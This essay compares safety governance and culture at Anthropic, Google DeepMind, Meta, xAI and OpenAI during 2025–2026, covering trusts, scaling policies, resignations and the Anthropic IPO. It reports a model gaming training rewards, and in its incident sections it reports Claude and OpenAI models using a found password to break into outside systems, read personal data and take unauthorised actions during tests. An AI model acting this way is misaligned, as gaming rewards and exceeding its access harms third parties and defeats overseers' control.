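The board could overrule both men. In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the flotation, the company explained that its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic. They appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

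The trust chooses four directors, but a committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of those choices, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The trust and the founders might then each have three directors, and both would have to accept the seventh. Fried thought the changes made before the company went public had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed.

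The founders could also dissolve the trust, but only if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard law professor, imagined a dispute over whether to hold back a model for two months of extra tests, in which founders and employees sided against the trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compared Anthropic's arrangements with those at OpenAI in 2023, when employees and investors reversed the board's dismissal of Altman within days. Anthropic's trustees have clearer legal rights than most boards, but they too would struggle to run a company whose staff had turned against them.

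The trustees do not normally rule on individual models. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reported a former employee's doubt that the trust "has any meaningful power". *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) described an important exception to the trustees' usual role. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its model adds little to the risks that rivals already create, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, so either can veto the decision.

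Few of the people who hold these powers have made their careers in AI safety. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan does have experience in an industry where a regulator can keep a product off the market. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the trust looked like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

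### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its first scaling policy, published in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if it could not protect them as the policy required. It dropped that promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes Risk Reports and a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy in place of fixed conditions. It wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of the goals would need people in different departments to work together.

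Kaplan told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals raced ahead. Whether he is right depends on how the rivals would respond. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of disaster and a rival's carries 2%, for a combined risk of about 3%. If Anthropic paused, the rival might use the extra customers and researchers to move faster, which would raise its own risk. The pause would increase the combined risk if the rival's rose to 3.5%, but reduce it if the rival's rose only to 2.5%. Nobody can measure these risks, and any company that considers itself the most careful can use the same argument.

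Anthropic was willing to lose money over another principle that month. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue. The department responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, which also threatened sales to defence contractors. Anthropic's two decisions in February are consistent if it feared falling behind more than losing a sale, since turning away a customer doesn't let a rival build a better model first.

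### Pauses before and after the July incidents

Giving up the promise did not stop Anthropic from pausing work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, describes four interruptions that year:

| When | What Anthropic stopped | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | It discarded three days of training | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks |
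| April | Changes to the practice tasks in its training | About a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| April | Most new product features | Until each team met set standards, in most cases by early summer | Security, reliability and privacy |
| After the July incidents | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Models had broken into real computer systems |

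During the freeze on practice tasks, staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and fixed those tasks before returning them to training. For the wider security drive, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. The 150 engineers were about 3% of Anthropic's workforce in November, and far fewer than the 8,500 engineers whose normal work Microsoft stopped in 2002. But they could return to their old work only when their teams had met strict criteria, so a manager could not just wait for a deadline to pass.

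Both April decisions came before Anthropic knew that its models had attacked anyone, whereas OpenAI's largest concessions to safety that year followed a public failure. This contrast is some of the best evidence that safety work has more influence at Anthropic. However, the account is Anthropic's own, published a month after the company admitted to serious incidents. Customers also wanted much of this work, since they pay partly for reliability and privacy.

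The freeze on features had no visible effect on sales. Alba and colleagues reported second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, which implies growth to about two and a half times the first quarter's figure. A company growing that quickly can spare some engineers from feature work, but doing so will be harder when growth is slow.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had also delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A stolen model could do great harm, but models are also the company's most valuable property, so the delay served both the public and investors. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

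### What Anthropic missed

The security drive did not cover tests run by outside partners. In one of these tests, a partner mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. The prospectus described four models that reached real systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data. NDTV called this an escape, but Anthropic pointed out that the connection was open, so its models had not needed to break out of anything.

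The earliest incident happened in April, the month Anthropic began its security drive, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested it would ever have found the incidents on its own. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

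Another gap lasted longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In these cases, safety work failed because nobody had noticed the problem, and no manager is known to have rejected a warning.

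### Two resignations and a flotation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, including himself and the company, to let their values govern their actions. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic that week. Sharma did not name a decision he objected to, and the new scaling policy appeared two weeks later, so it is unclear from the letter whether he had argued against it.

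When Jacob Coxon left in September, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Amodei answered with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, whatever its rivals did.

METR, one of the independent groups, has since found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Evaluators were thus able to publish a finding that critics could use against the company, but their report does not show whether an evaluator's finding would change a release.

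Amodei has described pacing in a way that leaves room for this acceleration. He told CNBC that a company that used to drive at 60 miles per hour and could now drive at 200 might choose 90 and spend the remaining effort on safety. At 90 it would still be going 50% faster than before. On the day Anthropic went public, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in a system's safety, although Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. Anthropic's August post offers a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing between putting safety ahead of speed inside one company, which Anthropic says it already does, and a slowdown across the field, which needs other companies and governments.

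Anthropic's IPO on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Nine days later, Nolan reported that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Her report drew on interviews with three former employees and two other people who knew the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that it remained true to its vision of showing that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

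Other insiders have given different accounts. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that the company would choose safety over making money. Former employees quoted in the NDTV column worried more about conformity than dilution, because they had found it hard to contradict the prevailing view of existential risk. Both complaints could be accurate. If long-serving staff assume that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, a newcomer who shares their fears but wants the company to stop may find it as hard to be heard as someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated.

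Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion when the company went public. That is an average of about $44 million each, or about $17 million for the other employees if the total includes the founders' shares. Many own far less than the average. An employee with $17 million in shares would lose $1.7 million if news of a delayed model cut the price by 10%.

Rohan Sharma suggested that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than $500 billion over about a decade, which averages roughly $12 billion every 90 days. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before it went public, and customers would keep paying for its existing models. It could therefore afford to delay one model, although it expects to spend hundreds of billions within two years. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted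 in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. As of late November, the company had not been public long enough to face that test.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 as a research laboratory, and Google bought it in 2014. For years it was best known for scientific work, such as programs that mastered the board game Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. It also negotiated with Google for more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, supplies the Gemini models for Google's search engine, phones, office software and cloud customers, and since late 2024 it has also run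 the Gemini chatbot.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers found it harder to publish results that might help competitors or embarrass the company. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

Legg, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since before he founded the company, is its chief AGI scientist and leads an internal council on AGI safety. Hassabis also takes those dangers seriously, but he is responsible for Gemini's success, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes the final decisions about Google's products.

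Google's clearest conflict between safety and a product began before the merger. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google engineers had built a capable chatbot by 2021, but executives would not release it, partly because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Two of the engineers left to start their own company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

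The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their report before it went to senior staff. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks, and that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether to launch. Google said the debate had led it to release Bard as a limited experiment, so the reviewers may have influenced the form of the launch.

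Later disputes concerned what Google told the public. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first report on the model's safety tests 22 days later, although it had promised to publish such reports for important new models. Google said the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model before releasing it. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking an international commitment. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The delay meant that outsiders could not check the tests while millions of people were starting to use the model, though it does not show that the tests themselves were late or poor.

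### Meta

Meta offers its AI assistant for free in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns its money from advertising. Product engineers have dominated the company since Mark Zuckerberg founded it, but in 2013 it also opened a respected research laboratory under the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of human extinction from AI are unfounded. Since 2025, the company's most advanced AI work has been done in a division led by Alexandr Wang, who previously ran a training data supplier.

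In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the company's generative AI product group. Meta said this would help it build safety into those products. The team may have had little influence to lose. Business Insider had reported earlier that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before other teams would adopt its proposals. In 2025 NPR obtained internal documents that described a plan for software to handle up to 90% of the company's reviews of privacy and social risks. Meta said people would still judge new and complicated cases.

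No top executive at Meta seems to have a career that depends on AI safety. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed romantic conversations with children. The company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages, which it called mistaken.

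Zuckerberg appears to have settled a related dispute. In January 2026, Reuters described messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit. They show that safety staff objected to chatbot companions that could have romantic exchanges with minors. One employee wrote that Zuckerberg had decided against parental controls. Meta accused the state of selecting documents that gave a false impression. Zuckerberg also made the final decision in Facebook's earlier disputes over its integrity teams.

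In September 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If so, safety work can affect Meta's releases too. But he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. Judging how much Meta gave up would require knowing the planned launch date and the test result that changed it.

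### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with machine-learning researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Google. It offers its chatbot, Grok, mainly to users of his social network X and to individual subscribers, but also sells access to businesses and the US government. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk has promoted Grok as less censored than its rivals, so refusing a request can count against the product in a way it would not at Anthropic.

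xAI's safety team was very small. The Washington Post reported that it had two or three members for most of 2025, and CNN that three people with safety duties left shortly before the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026. According to CNN, Musk had complained to staff about limits on Grok's image tool some weeks earlier. In February a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. The company restricted the image tool only after several governments had started investigations and two had blocked Grok.

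Musk replied to such reports that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and that a separate department would have no power and would exist to calm outsiders. He said Tesla and SpaceX made safe products without one. Meta's Responsible AI team seems to have been close to powerless, which gives his objection some support. But SpaceX needs a government licence for its commercial launches, and NASA examined its crew capsule for years before approving it for regular flights. Nobody outside xAI has comparable authority over Grok. If safety is everyone's job, it also matters how xAI treats engineers whose safety work annoys the chief executive.

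### The five companies side by side

| Company | Product and customers | Founding or dominant profession | Who speaks for safety at the top | What it did in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, mostly for businesses that pay by use | Machine-learning researchers worried about AI | Responsible Scaling Officer, who has also been chief science officer; trust that elects most directors | Dropped its promise to pause alone, but moved engineers from product work to security |
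| Google DeepMind | Gemini, for Google's users and cloud customers | Research scientists | A co-founder who leads a safety council | Withheld a chatbot until a rival released one; published a safety report late |
| Meta | Free assistants paid for by advertising | Product engineers | No dedicated executive known | Rejected parental controls, according to staff; later delayed a Muse model |
| xAI | Grok, mostly for users of X and subscribers | Researchers under an entrepreneur | Musk himself | Restricted its image tool after governments intervened |
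| OpenAI | ChatGPT, mostly for consumers, with growing business sales | Machine-learning researchers, joined by many product engineers | Head of safety under a research executive; board committee that can halt a release | Released several products despite doubts; paused training and shelved a model in 2026 |

Founders' beliefs about AI risk are a weak guide to their companies' safety practice. Musk warned about AI for a decade, helped to start OpenAI because of those fears, and in March 2023 signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yet xAI has the weakest safety record of the five companies. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg all signed a statement that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies have behaved quite differently from one another. Giving up a senior job over safety, as Amodei did,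 may be a better sign of how a founder will act, but only one of the five companies is led by a founder who did this.

A research culture cannot explain much of the difference either, because all four companies share one. Most of them started with it. Curi described many leading developers as former research laboratories that prized openness and collaboration. Meta did not start that way, but it has had a strong laboratory since 2013. Researchers may still matter in other ways, for instance by threatening to leave.

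Business customers do not seem to fully explain the pattern, although they fit it best at first sight because Anthropic depends on them most and made the largest known changes before a public failure. Google and OpenAI also have many business customers, and Microsoft neglected security for years while selling to almost every large company in the world. Anthropic's customers may explain which dangers it chose to address. Its largest reassignment of product staff was to work on security, reliability and privacy, which matter to the people who pay for Claude.

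Competition explains when Anthropic and Google released their chatbots better than their founders or cultures do. Anthropic, a small company full of people worried about AI, finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. Google, a much larger company with a search business to protect, was also keeping its chatbot from the public. After ChatGPT's success, they released their chatbots within about a week of each other in March 2023. Neither company's founders or culture had changed in those few months.

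### Why five companies give no firm answer

The five companies also differ in age, size, ownership, wealth, number of users and how much they publish. Suppose two of the five have good safety records, and exactly two of the five share some irrelevant feature. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so there is a one-in-ten chance that the same two have both. With ten such features, each independent of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one matches the good records perfectly by luck.

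The features are related, which makes their effects even harder to separate. Anthropic has the most safety-minded founders, mostly business customers, an independent trust and the most detailed published policies. The founders created the trust and chose the policies, and their reputation for safety may have attracted the customers. No other company in the table has three of these features without the fourth, so nobody can say what Anthropic would be like if it depended on advertising.

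The record of conflicts is uneven too. Anthropic publishes long accounts of its own mistakes, journalists and lawsuits have exposed many of Meta's, and Google has had fewer public resignations over safety than OpenAI. One company may therefore look less careful than another just because it is more open or its staff talk to reporters.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents despite their very different cultures. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests for Anthropic, and one took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies had protected their customers better than they had monitored their own tests. Both were training models to persist with difficult tasks, and Anthropic's researchers found that flawed training tasks could make a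 model willing to attack other systems to get a high score. The way both companies trained and tested models is therefore a more likely cause of the accidents than anything specific to either company's culture.

The companies differed more in what happened beforehand. OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring and believed they had been ignored. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have given such a warning, and the company found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. OpenAI has claimed that every major developer found the same problem, but much less is public about tests at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.
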